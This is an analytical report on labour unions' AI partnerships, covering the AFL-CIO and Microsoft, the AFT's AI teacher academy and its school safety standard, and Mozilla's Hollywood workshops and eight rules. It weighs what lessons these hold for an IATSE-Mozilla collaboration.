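Microsoft promised to hold learning sessions with its AI experts in the winter of 2024 and workshops for particular occupations from 2024 to 2026. It would also host "labor summits", where workers would help its developers and researchers design "worker-centered technology". IATSE and Mozilla used almost the same phrase three years later. On policy, both sides would support more apprenticeships and more funding for career and technical education, neither of which limits how an employer uses AI.

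The agreement also included a framework for neutrality agreements, in which an employer promises not to oppose its workers' efforts to form a union. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) had already negotiated one for video game workers at two Microsoft companies, Activision and ZeniMax, and the framework made similar agreements possible for every union in the AFL-CIO. *Microsoft and Labor Unions Form 'Historic' Alliance on AI* (Davalos and Eidelson, 2023) described the framework as a "template", so a union may still have had to settle the details with Microsoft.

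IATSE had good reason to welcome this promise. The union wrote in *Tech Meets Labor* that it was a party to the agreement through the AFL-CIO, and its organiser Ben Speight pointed out that Microsoft and its subsidiaries increasingly produce entertainment. But the promise covers only people who work for Microsoft, so it could help an animator at one of the company's game studios but not a film editor whose employer buys Microsoft's software.

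GeekWire described the agreement as part of Microsoft's public campaign to set itself apart from its rivals on AI and jobs.

### What had followed by 2026

Some of the promised sessions took place, but on a smaller scale than the teachers' union wanted. In July 2025 its president, Randi Weingarten, said that two summers of joint symposiums had "never reached critical mass", Government Technology reported. A critic who attended an AI conference held by Microsoft and the union called it marketing rather than education in Truthdig's *Randi Weingarten’s AI Betrayal*. Neither Microsoft nor the AFL-CIO appears to have published attendance figures or a list of the workshops due by the end of this year.

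There is even less evidence that workers changed any product. Neither side seems to have named a feature that Microsoft added, changed or removed because of a labour summit. Such changes may exist, but outsiders cannot count them because developers rarely record where an idea came from. IATSE and Mozilla could avoid this problem by keeping a public log of workers' requests. If a sound mixer asked a developer to make a tool label every artificial noise, the log would record the date of the request, the developer's answer and the version that included the change.

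Neither side appears to have published a count of workplaces that unionised under the framework. The nearest success was mostly the CWA's. People's World's *Early victory on the AI front* reported that 376 ZeniMax workers had won a tentative agreement on AI, with six principles for how the company develops and uses it, and suggested that the federation's pact had produced an immediate result. That is unlikely, because the CWA had its own neutrality agreement and must have been bargaining with ZeniMax before the federation signed. The case is still encouraging for neutrality agreements in general, because ZeniMax's workers had a union and it got the company to accept terms on AI.

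No law or government policy can be traced to the joint policy work either. The clearest result of the 2023 agreement is the teachers' academy. In an email to members the day it launched, Weingarten wrote that Microsoft had worked with the AFT on AI through the federation's collaboration.

### The AFL-CIO's eight principles

In October 2025 the AFL-CIO set out an AI policy without Microsoft. By then the federation represented nearly 15 million people, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). The eight principles in the AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) are much more demanding than the policy aims of 2023. Under these principles, employers should negotiate before they adopt AI and give notice before they cut jobs. Workers should be able to appeal when AI affects their pay, hours or dismissal, and to override AI where safety is at stake. Companies that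 harm workers with AI should face large financial penalties.

IATSE's leaders had commented on a draft, mainly about copyright. The third principle calls for explicit consent and payment before anyone trains AI on creative work. Hollywood's writers and actors won far less in 2026, when studios agreed only to notify them of certain licences and hold talks.

The fifth principle calls for workers to have a voice in AI research and development. The federation argues that workers often end up using the tools, that they know what a job needs better than a distant engineer, and that tools usually fail when developers ignore workers. But its specific demand is that governments require the research projects they fund to involve workers and unions.

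In her column for IATSE Local 695, Arnold described the principles more broadly, as putting workers "at the forefront" of research and development. The federation supports her reading in its introduction, where it asks for workers' input without mentioning public money. A demand limited to publicly funded research would be easier to put into practice, since a government can attach conditions to a grant. But it would not apply to a company that built a video generator with its investors' money, and private companies make most of the tools that worry film crews.

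The principles are not binding. In an AFL-CIO release, Chrissy Lynch, who co-chairs a task force of the federation's state branches, called them "a clear road map" for lawmakers and employers. The principles don't mention the agreement with Microsoft. Their passage on research and development would have been an obvious place to describe a product that workers had improved at a labour summit, so the lack of an example is weak evidence that the federation had no good one.

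### The teachers' academy

The AFT and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers, announced the National Academy for AI Instruction on 8 July 2025. Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025) reported that the academy had a $23 million budget and aimed to train more than 400,000 teachers for free. According to The Independent's *Big Tech training teachers to prepare classrooms for AI revolution*, Microsoft is giving $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $8 million and another $2 million in technical help, and Anthropic $500,000.

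The target is about one in ten American teachers, and the funding comes to $57.50 for each of them. Those teachers have about 7.2 million students, according to The 74's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech’s bottom line?* (2025), so the companies are paying roughly $3.20 per student.

Weingarten compared the academy to union training centres for carpenters and electricians, where companies come to the union to agree on standards. IATSE's training fund is closer to that model than the academy is. A building contractor pays to train carpenters because it needs to hire them, whereas an AI company would like teachers as customers rather than employees.

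The results so far are hard to measure. In October 2025, about 50 teachers attended a three-hour workshop in San Antonio, where they made lesson plans with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and two tools designed for education. *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses* (Sparks, 2026) reported that about 50 more met in New York in March 2026 to build AI agents. A photo caption in that article calls the New York meeting the academy's first training session, so the union may have run the San Antonio workshop separately.

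The academy does not appear to have published how many teachers it has trained. It would have to hold 1,600 workshops of that size a year to reach its target. It also offers online training, which could account for many of the teachers, but finishing an online course is weaker evidence of what a teacher can do. No study seems to have tested whether the training improves teaching.

### Did the companies buy influence over teachers?

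Critics objected to the academy as soon as the union announced it. Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, called it "a storefront" and argued that a union should help workers resist the technology industry's plans. Benjamin Riley, the founder of a think tank on AI and learning, told The 74 that people should "100% worry" that the companies wanted market share. The article in Truthdig called the academy a Trojan horse that would give the industry lasting power over schools.

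Weingarten replied that nobody else was offering schools this kind of money. "We went to them — they didn’t come to us," she said. Truthdig reports that the investor Roy Bahat first proposed the academy, but also quotes him as saying that the union drove the process. Both accounts could be true if Bahat suggested the idea before Weingarten approached the companies.

The union also required that teachers design and lead the courses, that the union own them, and that the courses include tools from several companies. Rob Weil, the union's research and policy director, said that developers who wouldn't accept this "don't get to engage with us". *In the AI Revolution, Who Gets to Lead the Nation’s Classrooms?* (Buyinza, 2026) reports that John Holleran, who teaches at the academy, said in June 2026 that the companies played no part in writing the courses. Holleran and Weil both speak for the union's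 side, but no critic seems to have identified a lesson that a company wrote.

The companies' $23 million did not stop the union from seeking taxes and restrictions on the industry. In May 2026, Weingarten called for a ban on AI tools for elementary school students and a tax on large technology companies (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*). She also wanted the government to fund research and teacher training independent of AI developers. In July, the union's delegates voted to campaign for a tax on AI developers and for AI protections in labour contracts (Sparks, 2026, *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities*).

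A milder criticism is harder to answer. Alex Kotran, who runs an AI education charity, noted that the union's involvement could make the training more acceptable to school districts, which companies can't easily buy through advertising. Company staff also visit the academy to answer questions and collect feedback from teachers. These visits give the companies useful product research, but they are also the kind of contact between workers and developers that the AFL-CIO wanted from its labour summits.

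A course that uses several companies' tools avoids favouring one of them, but it may still favour the industry. A trainer in San Antonio told the teachers that AI, "like it or not, is part of our world". She may well be right, but a three-hour workshop on making lesson plans with chatbots leaves little time to discuss whether a class needs chatbots. Researchers could measure the training's effect by comparing how much trained and untrained teachers later use AI, and what their schools buy, but nobody appears to have done this.

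The National Education Association, the country's largest teachers' union, took a much smaller grant of $325,000 from Microsoft to help train at least 10,000 members in a year, or at most $32.50 each. The union set similar conditions on who designs and owns the courses. A union can more easily give up a smaller grant if the company behaves badly, but it also has fewer chances to ask for something in return.

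### The safety standard of 2026

The AFT also asked technology companies to accept a legally binding standard for AI products in schools. Microsoft accepted it on 9 September 2026, and two months later AFT (2026) announced that Anthropic had signed too. OpenAI, the second-largest donor, does not appear to have signed. In May, Weingarten had said the companies were slow to accept the standard because they would have to change their products.

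*Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) lists the main terms of Microsoft's agreement. Microsoft can't use data from students or teachers to train AI, except for some safety data. It must report data breaches within 72 hours, explain its tools in plain language and keep companion chatbots away from students. According to *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026), districts that adopt the standard can cancel their contracts and seek damages if a company breaks it. Microsoft also accepted audits and yearly certification.

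Accounts differ on whether a district must act to get these protections. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said they would apply to every district the company works with from 1 November. 何 (2026), in *美國教師聯盟與 Anthropic 簽約 為校園 AI 設資安與透明標準*, reported that Anthropic's terms would apply automatically to Claude for Teachers and to existing contracts. But the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) applies the ten principles to customers that have "opted in", and according to Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet*, districts can add the protections to their agreements. A district that wants to rely on the protections in court would be wise to put them in its contract.

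The text also expires after two years unless both sides renew it, and it covers only products designed mainly for education. It might not apply, for example, when a teacher pastes a student's essay into a general-purpose office assistant.

The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objects that the union signed the standard with Microsoft, which funds the union's academy. This is a conflict of interest because the academy can expel a company that seriously breaks the standard and doesn't put things right, but it could lose more than half its funding if it expelled Microsoft. Districts can enforce their own contracts, however, so the standard doesn't depend entirely on the academy's willingness to act against a donor.

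Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, praised the privacy terms in its *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026) but feared that lawmakers would treat the deal as a substitute for legislation. Weingarten has said she wants the safeguards "embedded in law", according to Modan's *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (2026). A contract may even help her get such a law passed, because a company that already follows a rule has less reason to lobby against it.

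The union had unusual bargaining power that September. A week before Microsoft signed, New York City had announced a one-year moratorium on AI in its public schools, and the UFT supported it. Microsoft therefore had a commercial reason to reassure districts. IATSE doesn't have similar bargaining power with AI companies, because studios buy the tools and want to use them.

### How the Mozilla partnership compares

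| | AFL-CIO and Microsoft | Teachers' academy | IATSE and Mozilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | No published budget; Microsoft hosts the summits and supplies experts | Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not disclosed |
| Does the partner build or deploy the AI at issue? | Microsoft does both | The companies build it and schools deploy it | No; other companies build it and studios deploy it |
| Does anything bind an employer? | Microsoft's neutrality promise to its own workers | No; the standard binds AI companies | Nothing published |

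Mozilla has much less to gain from film crews' use of AI than Microsoft has from teachers' use of it, so IATSE avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But IATSE also gives up some power, because Mozilla can only ask the makers of a video generator to change their software, whereas Microsoft could change its own after meeting with teachers. The partners should still disclose who funds the work, since a donor with an interest in AI could influence the research through a grant to either of them.

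None of the money or training in these cases led an employer to promise to limit its use of AI. Employers agreed to AI terms when unions bargained with them directly, as at ZeniMax and in St. Paul, Minnesota, where the teachers' union recently won AI language in its contract. A commentary in Social Europe on the Microsoft agreement argues that collective bargaining is the best way to regulate AI at work if unions have enough expertise of their own. IATSE has begun to build that expertise by appointing Arnold, and it gained some from the Carnegie Mellon researchers in 2024.

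The teachers' standard is probably the most useful model for Mozilla, which could help IATSE write a similar one for film and television. AI companies would sign it, and studios could add it to their software contracts. Studios might accept a ban on training AI with unreleased footage, because they want to protect that footage as much as school districts want to protect students' records. They would not have that reason to accept limits on how many illustrators an AI tool replaces, so IATSE would have to bargain for those limits separately.

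The partners would need a broader definition of a covered product than the teachers used. Many of the image generators that concept artists use are general-purpose tools, so a standard limited to software designed mainly for filmmaking would exclude them. It would be safer to cover any AI tool that a studio uses on a production, even if the tool was made for another market.

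## What Mozilla learned from Hollywood creatives in 2025

The Mozilla Foundation has already published a set of voluntary rules for AI in Hollywood. The rules came out of five workshops that the Foundation held in Los Angeles in early 2025 with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. The workshops show how Mozilla does research with people in the entertainment business, though it is unclear how many participants were crew members.

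### The five assemblies

The organisers called the workshops assemblies. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Imaginative Intelligences*, 91 people took part, in groups of 12 to 20. They did listening exercises in blindfolds, made models by hand and held discussions with a facilitator. The organisers filmed and transcribed everything and collected about 30 hours of audio, or roughly six hours per session.

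Gabriel Kahan, a technologist and Berggruen fellow, had developed the method at MIT and used it with groups that included gang members, police officers and homeless people. The invitation to the Hollywood sessions, the Berggruen Institute's *Imaginative Intelligences*, described a process designed to "break ingrained thought patterns" and build new ones. That is a reasonable aim for a workshop, but it makes a survey of the participants harder to interpret, because someone who has spent six hours discussing what makes art human may leave with stronger views on AI than they had when they arrived. The Foundation's announcement of the results doesn't make clear whether people answered before or after their session.

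The questions in the invitation were broad, such as why people create, how to keep chance in the creative process, and what musicians, storytellers and content creators need to thrive. None were about crews, working hours or staffing, so a sound mixer who had lost half her work would have had to raise the subject herself.

### The survey and its missing numbers

The Mozilla Foundation's *Hollywood Creatives Call for AI Redesign* (2025) reported that 97% of those who answered had adopted AI, but fewer than half felt confident in their technical knowledge of it. The Foundation divided participants into technologists and "creatives", such as musicians and filmmakers. 63% of the creatives felt unrepresented in debates about AI and in its development. Two thirds of creatives and three quarters of technologists worried about AI's effect on economic opportunity. Job displacement was the most common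 single worry, named by almost a quarter of participants.

The Foundation did not say in its announcement how many people answered. If all 91 did, 97% is 88 people. The Foundation also did not say how many were technologists, which matters more for the smaller percentages. When asked which AI tools were missing, 31% of technologists wanted ethical labelling. If 16 technologists answered, that was five people. Among creatives, 24% wanted personalisation, although the Foundation wrote that they "overwhelmingly" pointed to it.

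The 97% adoption figure is the least surprising result, because the organisers had invited people to spend most of a day on AI, and some of them worked in technology. "Adoption" could also include anyone who had tried a chatbot a few times.

The percentages describe only the 91 people who attended. The organisers chose whom to invite, and only people with the time and interest came, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for the industry as a whole. For a random sample of 91 Hollywood workers, it would have been about ten percentage points. The participants could still tell Mozilla a great deal about why artists like or dislike AI, and their reasons could help it write better questions for a larger survey. The Mozilla Foundation (2026) later called the project a qualitative portrait of creative workers, which describes the evidence more accurately than the percentages do.

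Participants included filmmakers, producers, animators, performers, musicians, composers, technologists and academics. Animators are the only group on the Foundation's list that clearly falls under IATSE, although "filmmakers" could include editors or camera operators. The Foundation gave no count of below-the-line workers in its announcement or on the project page.

If ten of the participants were crew members chosen at random, there would be only a 40% chance that at least one of them had a problem that affected one crew member in 20. Ziyaad Bhorat, who was on the team behind the assemblies, now argues that the technology industry has focused too much on studios and stars. Mozilla itself seems to have given crews little attention in its first Hollywood project.

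The small number of crew members among the participants probably affected the conclusions too. Participants argued that AI speeds up work but removes the struggle that gives art its depth. A composer might well agree, but a visual effects artist who traces a figure through 200 frames may not find that work creative, and she is paid for the hours it takes. If AI does the tracing, her main loss is income, and a more thoughtfully designed tool would not restore that income.

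### Eight rules for software makers

The Foundation and the Berggruen Institute published "Hollywood's 8 Rules for AI" in October 2025. The rules set out aims but don't require specific features or tests. The table suggests what a software maker might build to follow each rule and what an outsider could check.

| Rule | What a software maker might build | Could anyone check? |
|---|---|---|
| Build for process, not just output | Rough alternatives and a saved history of versions, instead of one finished image | The features, yes; whether artists explore more, only through a study of users |
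| Encourage randomness and glitchiness | A control for how much results vary | Yes, by repeating one request many times, but the rule sets no minimum |
| Keep friction in the creative flow | Questions or limits before the tool generates anything | Their presence, yes; their value to the artist, hardly |
| Protect lineage and give credit | Records of training data and a way to trace sources | Partly, with access to those records |
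| Put human purpose at the center | A step where the artist states an aim, which the tool then follows | Partly, if artists rate the results without knowing which tool made them |
| Make AI transparent and conversational | A view of each step, with controls to change it | The controls, yes; whether the explanation is true, with difficulty |
| Value deliberate slowness and depth | Layered files that an artist can develop over weeks | The layers, yes; the depth, no |
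| Design for the whole creative ecosystem | A study of effects on workers before release | Whether the maker published one, yes; whether it changed the design, only with internal records |

A software maker could claim to follow most of these rules without changing much. Many image generators already let users vary the results or save versions. The rules on friction and slowness would require bigger changes, but they conflict with the reason studios buy AI. An illustrator may want a tool that makes her stop and think, but her employer would probably choose a faster one, and the employer decides under the 2024 contract.

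The last rule is the closest to IATSE's concerns. Its explanation in the 2025 announcement listed "labor, culture, and social impacts" as things for makers to consider. The explanation in a petition version, the Mozilla Foundation's *8 Rules for AI from Creative Communities*, refers to people, culture and community but omits "labor". This may be only an edit for a wider audience, but a union would want the word restored.

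None of the eight rules mentions pay, consent or the number of people a production hires. In the earlier example, the studio could still decide not to hire Ben even if Ana's image generator met all eight rules. At best, the rules would lead to better tools for the IATSE members who keep their jobs.

### How a tool could trace its sources

The rule on lineage is the easiest to turn into a technical requirement. In the 2025 version, AI "should" trace where its inspirations come from, and in the petition it "must". Suppose Carla, a costume designer, puts 30 sketches online, and an image generator later produces a beaded coat that looks like her work. To credit her properly, the generator's maker would have to find out whether her sketches influenced the coat.

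It would first need a list of every image used in training, with the artist's name where possible. The list would show whether Carla's sketches were included, but not whether they mattered. During training, each drawing slightly changes a very large number of values inside the model, and every later image depends on all those values. A generator doesn't normally keep the drawings and paste pieces of them together.

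The most direct test is to train the model twice, with and without Carla's sketches, and measure how badly each version does at reproducing the coat:

influence of the sketches = error without them − error with them

If the error is 0.46 without the sketches and 0.40 with them, their influence is 0.06. That difference could still be chance, because two training runs never give exactly the same model. To check, the maker could remove 30 random costume sketches instead and repeat this 20 times. If the error never rises by more than 0.02, Carla's sketches very probably helped shape the coat.

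With 100,000 artists in the training data and one day per training run, testing each artist once would take 274 years on a single system. A maker would instead have to estimate influence without retraining, or search for training images that resemble the coat. Resemblance is weaker evidence, since Carla and another designer may both have copied a coat from the 1920s. The retraining test can also miss an artist's influence. If fans had posted copies of Carla's sketches elsewhere, removing only the originals might change very little, and she would wrongly get no credit.

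An auditor could check a tracing tool without knowing how it works. The maker would train a small model on sketches by 100 designers and leave out 100 others with similar styles. The auditor would then request one image in the style of each of the 200 and see which designers the tool credited. If it credited 80 of the designers in the training data and 15 of those left out, it would have missed a fifth of the real sources, and about one in six of its credits would be false. The maker would have to cooperate with the audit, and the eight rules give nobody the power to require that.

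Tracing files within a production is much easier. MovieLabs' *Building Foundations for Trusted and Reliable AI in Media Creation Workflows* describes work on recording where a production's files came from and who contributed to them. MovieLabs is the major studios' joint research organisation, so the studios evidently see some value in such records. If Carla worked on a film and a colleague fed her sketch into a generator, the record could connect her to the result. It would not show whose drawings the generator's maker had trained it on, and credit would not entitle her to payment in either case.

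### What came of the assemblies

The invitation told participants that their ideas would inform fellowships, policy frameworks, grants and research at the Mozilla Foundation. The easiest results to identify are publications and events. In January 2026 the Foundation released a free digital magazine based on the sessions and printed 500 copies. According to *Hollywood's AI Reckoning* (Lewis, 2026), it also turned the assemblies into a series for other cities, with Mumbai next, and the rules contributed to Copyforward, an April 2026 symposium on copyright.

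In the petition and its announcement of the magazine, the Foundation does not name any AI company that changed a product because of the rules. The magazine was meant to give creative workers knowledge and confidence in dealing with AI, and it may have done so for some readers.

### What Mozilla means by trustworthy AI

Mozilla's wider idea of trustworthy AI is stricter than the eight rules in that it combines human agency with "enforceable corporate accountability", as IATSE put it when announcing the partnership. Mozilla's stated principles are privacy, fairness, trust, safety and transparency.

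Human agency is one of the principles in the Mozilla Manifesto, the group's founding statement of values. In its strategy for 2026 to 2028, Mozilla (2025) described this as designing technology so that people can shape their own experiences online. The strategy also prioritises privacy, open source software and spreading control of technology among more organisations. Mozilla promises that its own products will offer a genuine choice between useful, trustworthy AI and "no AI at all".

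IATSE's members don't have that choice at work, because studios can require them to use AI. To give a film editor similar control, the partners would have to define human agency differently, perhaps as a right to reject AI output she considers bad.

Accountability fits union work more naturally, since union contracts already give workers a way to enforce promises. Mozilla has mostly looked to governments for enforcement. Its 2020 paper on trustworthy AI called for regulation, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups. The site criticises the Foundation for relying on ambiguous terms such as "misinformation". Whether or not that criticism is justified, "fairness" would be similarly ambiguous in a contract. An arbitrator could not easily decide whether an AI scheduling tool was fair, but could decide whether it had given older grips fewer days than equally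 qualified younger ones.

Mozilla had some contact with Hollywood unions before this partnership. In *The Art of AI*, an episode of Mozilla's podcast, the comedy writer Van Robichaux talked about going on strike as a member of the writers' union's AI working group. He recalled reading about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and emailing the company's chief executive. The interview gave Mozilla no experience of sharing data or agreeing on findings with a union.

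### Google's money and Mozilla's independence

The Mozilla Foundation gets much of its money from the companies it owns. According to Mozilla, it received $18.6 million in royalties from the Mozilla Corporation and other parts of the group in 2023, compared with $7.8 million in donations and grants.

The Corporation earns most of its money from search engines, above all Google, which pay to be available in Firefox. The strategy document lists search as about 85% of revenue in one place and 80% in another. If the royalties came from search in the same proportion, roughly 60% of the money the Foundation received from these sources in 2023 began as search income. Google, which also makes AI image and video generators, is one of the technology companies the partners want to hold accountable, yet it indirectly pays for a large part of Mozilla's share of the work.

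Critics have worried about this dependence for years, mostly for business reasons. gHacks' *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024) argued that it had never been wise to rely so heavily on one company, and noted that Mozilla's income from subscriptions and advertising, which was supposed to reduce the dependence, had also fallen. The group's structure makes the money hard to follow. The Libre News' *Behind Mozilla's finances* complains that most commentators treat the Foundation and its companies as one organisation, and notes that their audited accounts are published together.

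Mozilla answers that it is independent and can take risks. It has about $1.4 billion in reserves and no debt. At the group's planned 2026 spending of about $650 million, the reserves would last a little over two years. They would cover a Foundation budget of $30 million for more than 40 years, so the group could keep the Foundation going without Google's money if it chose to. The Foundation has also criticised Google's products, including YouTube, despite Google's funding.

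Replacing that money would take much longer. Mozilla wants its non-search income to grow by 20% a year from about $90 million in 2025. That would bring it to about $156 million in 2028, less than a quarter of the $658.5 million that Firefox brought in during 2024.

### Mozilla's AI products and the Mistral deal

Mozilla hopes that AI will provide some of the new income, so its commercial interest in AI goes beyond tools for programmers. By 2028, it wants every operating organisation in the group to have at least one flagship AI product that advances its values, up from 40% when it wrote the strategy. Firefox already has a test version of Smart Window, a browsing mode with an AI assistant. Mozilla's venture fund owns stakes in more than ten open source AI companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable AI models. The group also has the Mozilla Data Collective, which aims to build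 a data economy for AI around trust (Gillin, 2026, *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust*).

On 16 September 2026, less than three months before the IATSE announcement, Mozilla announced a partnership with the French AI company Mistral. Firefox added Mistral Small 4 to Smart Window for users in the United States and Canada, and opened the test version to users in France. Mozilla presented the deal as a defence against a few large companies controlling the browser, the search engine and the AI model together. Users can still choose other models, and Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, Mozilla Corporation's chief executive, said the browser should be a place where AI providers compete.

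This is a good answer to a worry about monopoly, but it does much less for an artist whose drawings several AI companies have used without permission, because a choice among their models doesn't mean she consented or will be paid. Mozilla said it chose Mistral's model after evaluating its performance, including in several languages. In the announcement, it did not mention the model's training data or the rule on lineage that the Foundation had published 11 months earlier. A company can also call a model open source and let anyone download it without listing what it was trained on.

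In Mozilla's defence, the participants wrote their rules for creative tools, and a browser assistant that helps people find a lost web page is hardly a creative tool. The Corporation made the deal, but the Foundation owns the Corporation, so it is in a better position to apply the lineage rule there than at any other company. If the Foundation asked Mistral for a list of training sources and published the answer, IATSE could see how Mozilla handles a commercial partner that might prefer not to reply.

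The conflict would become more serious if the partnership began recommending software to crews. Mozilla has a financial interest in dozens of technology companies and could profit if productions bought from one of them. The union could choose outside testers to evaluate any product from a company in which the Mozilla group holds a stake.

Slowness could be a bigger problem than bias. Mozilla's list of its own weaknesses includes "Slow," along with a limited pool of staff with AI experience and a "mixed track record" of turning ideas into results. The assemblies took place in early 2025, and the Foundation published their results that October. With a similar delay now, the first findings would come out after IATSE's contracts with the studios expire.

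## Talks about AI among studios, leading filmmakers and technology companies

In the announcement published by IATSE, Ziyaad Bhorat of Mozilla argued that most of the technology industry's efforts to "bring Hollywood along on AI" had focused on "studios and marquee talent". The best-known deals and meetings largely fit that description. But Hollywood figures organised the most important meetings themselves, and some technologists have worked directly with artists.

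### The private meetings

In November 2023, the producer Kathleen Kennedy, then head of Lucasfilm, and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute (AFI), began a series of private meetings about how filmmakers should use AI. The participants kept the meetings secret until August 2026, when Rushfield (2026) described them in *First Look*, published in the entertainment newsletter The Ankler. The first meeting took place at the Los Angeles studio of Refik Anadol, an artist who works with AI, and later ones took place at the AFI. In mid-August 2026, 120 people took part in a larger event, which produced the group's first public document.

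Rushfield had attended off the record and could not publish the full list of participants. He wrote that they included Oscar-winning filmmakers, well-known actors, senior studio executives and major figures from Silicon Valley. Some of the Oscar winners could have been cinematographers or editors, and therefore IATSE members, but they would have come as famous individuals rather than as representatives of crews. Rushfield mentioned unions at the August event but did not name them.

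His account is well informed but not independent. According to The Ankler (2026), he and its editor, Janice Min, sometimes moderated the discussions.

Google's role in the talks is clearer than any other technology company's. Jessica Sittig, a technologist who had worked at Google and Apple, introduced Kennedy to Silicon Valley and suggested bringing the two industries together. Ruskin later brought in Mira Lane, Google's vice president of technology and society. Lane told Rushfield that the AFI was neutral ground because the heads of the big studios and "all the guilds" were on its board. She may have been including some IATSE locals, since several call themselves guilds, but a seat on the AFI's board would not show that they took part in the talks.

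The meetings are an imperfect test of Bhorat's claim. They brought technology companies together with powerful people in Hollywood, as he would expect, but a producer and a film school dean chose the guests.

### Three categories of AI use

The group's document, "Human Generative Workflows", starts from the complaint that "AI" can mean anything from noise reduction to a synthetic performance that replaces an actor. The group proposed three categories for the use of AI in finished footage. The last column of the table adds a consideration the group left out.

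| Category | What the group includes | How it could reduce crew work |
|---|---|---|
| Utility techniques and embedded AI | Tasks with a defined correct answer, such as removing noise, tracing figures and erasing wires | Effects artists now earn wages for tracing and wire removal |
| Human Generative Workflows | Generative models that artists control in detail, inside professional software | A few artists could do what once took a larger team |
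| Machine Generative | Likenesses, voices, performances or stories generated from prompts | A generated scene needs no set, costumes or camera crew |

The group thinks work in the first two categories can generally be copyrighted, but purely machine-generated work probably cannot. This gives studios a commercial reason to keep artists in control, though not to employ any particular number of them.

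A Human Generative Workflow might begin with artists painting reference pictures by hand. They use the pictures to adapt a generative model to the look they want, generate new images, paint over the mistakes and train the model again. They then assemble the scenes, choosing the camera positions, lighting and composition, and finish the film with ordinary compositing and colour work. The group mainly requires that artists lead the process, control it in detail and can keep revising the results.

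A model adapted in this way still depends on other people's art. One method the group mentions is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which adds a small number of new values to an existing model and trains only those. If one layer of the model is a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 values, or 16 million, a LoRA might add two grids of 4,000 by 16 values, or 128,000 in all, which is 0.8% of the original number. The 16 million original values do not change, and they may come from training on drawings by thousands of artists who never agreed to it.

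The group deliberately left training data, consent and "labor transition" for other discussions. Settling on a vocabulary first is reasonable, and a union could use these categories in a contract. But the document covers only finished footage, so it largely leaves out concept artists, whose work comes earlier. The group also wrote that Human Generative Workflows are not a tool for replacing writers and actors, but it gave no such assurance about crews.

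### Human control with fewer people

A workflow could easily meet the group's definition and still need fewer crew members. In the earlier example of the two illustrators, Ana could have detailed control throughout, painting the reference art, training the model, correcting its output and choosing every final image, but the studio still wouldn't have hired Ben.

A model trained on Ben's own drawings could even help replace him. The group recommends training on the team's artwork, but studios usually own the work artists make for them. Perkins Coie's *Why Studios Training AI on Artist Work Has Risks* warns that studios could exploit artists and reduce their future opportunities by training models on this work. The Animation Guild tried and failed to restrict the practice in its last contract talks.

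In an example Phil Saunders gave TheWrap in 2024, two illustrators did in three weeks what would normally take ten illustrators three months. That would cut paid work by 95%, from about 130 weeks to six, even though both illustrators could still direct and repaint every picture.

At least one company advertises something similar to what Saunders feared. Animaj, the studio behind the children's series "Pocoyo", says its AI models can cut production time by 85% while human animators refine the final look, according to Cartoon Brew's *Animation Jobs in the Age of AI*. If paid hours fell by as much, Animaj would have to make almost seven times as many episodes to give its animators the same amount of work. However, "production time" may mean the length of the schedule rather than hours worked, and the company has an interest in claiming a large reduction.

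The group's own example, "Dear Upstairs Neighbors", seems at first to show the opposite. The six-minute animated film, directed by Connie He, had a team of about 45 people, including veterans of Pixar and DreamWorks and researchers from Google DeepMind. Generative models produced every frame, while animators supplied rough animation to guide the movement and artists painted over results they disliked.

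Forty-five people is a lot for six minutes, but the number is hard to interpret without knowing how long each person worked. Some were engineers developing the method, and a later film might not need them. Repeated correction does take labour, as it did on the television production in the Otis College study. A sequel would probably need less correction because the studio could reuse the trained models.

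IATSE could make the categories much more useful by asking productions to report the hours worked next to each label. Suppose an effects shot counted as a Human Generative Workflow and took 30 hours, while comparable shots the year before took 80. The label would show that artists were still in control, but not that they had lost 50 hours of work on the shot.

### Deals with Lionsgate, A24 and Disney

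AI companies made several agreements with studios in 2026, and no crew union appears to have been a party to any of those described here.

On 11 June, Lionsgate expanded its partnership with Runway, which makes AI video generators. The studio took a stake in the company, and the two agreed to develop new films and series together, according to TheWrap's *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts* (2026). They planned to begin with short AI-generated series based on existing Lionsgate properties but did not name any. Whether these series reduce work for crews depends on whether Lionsgate would otherwise have paid to film them.

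Eleven days later, Google announced that it would invest $75 million in the independent studio A24 (Knapp, 2026, *Google Invests $75 Million in A24 for New AI Partnership*). According to the announcement, quoted in *A24 Films succumbs to the AI darkside* (Bellamy, 2026), A24 will get access to DeepMind's research, and DeepMind's researchers will help the studio develop new ways of working. Google does not get access to A24's films or data. This protects A24's property and, as a side effect, the crew work in its films, but it does not limit how A24 uses the resulting tools on its own productions.

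Many of A24's fans were angry about the partnership. Howard (2026) reported in *Google and A24's AI Partnership Announcement Is Not Going Down Well* that the studio said its tools would not resemble the "prompted generation type of AI" that makes people uncomfortable. The Kennedy group made almost the same distinction two months later. Gonzalez (2026) reported in *A24 Defends AI Partnership After Backlash* that A24 also said it would rather have "a seat at the table" than be on the sidelines. Arnold makes much the same case for crews, who have no deal comparable to A24's $75 million one.

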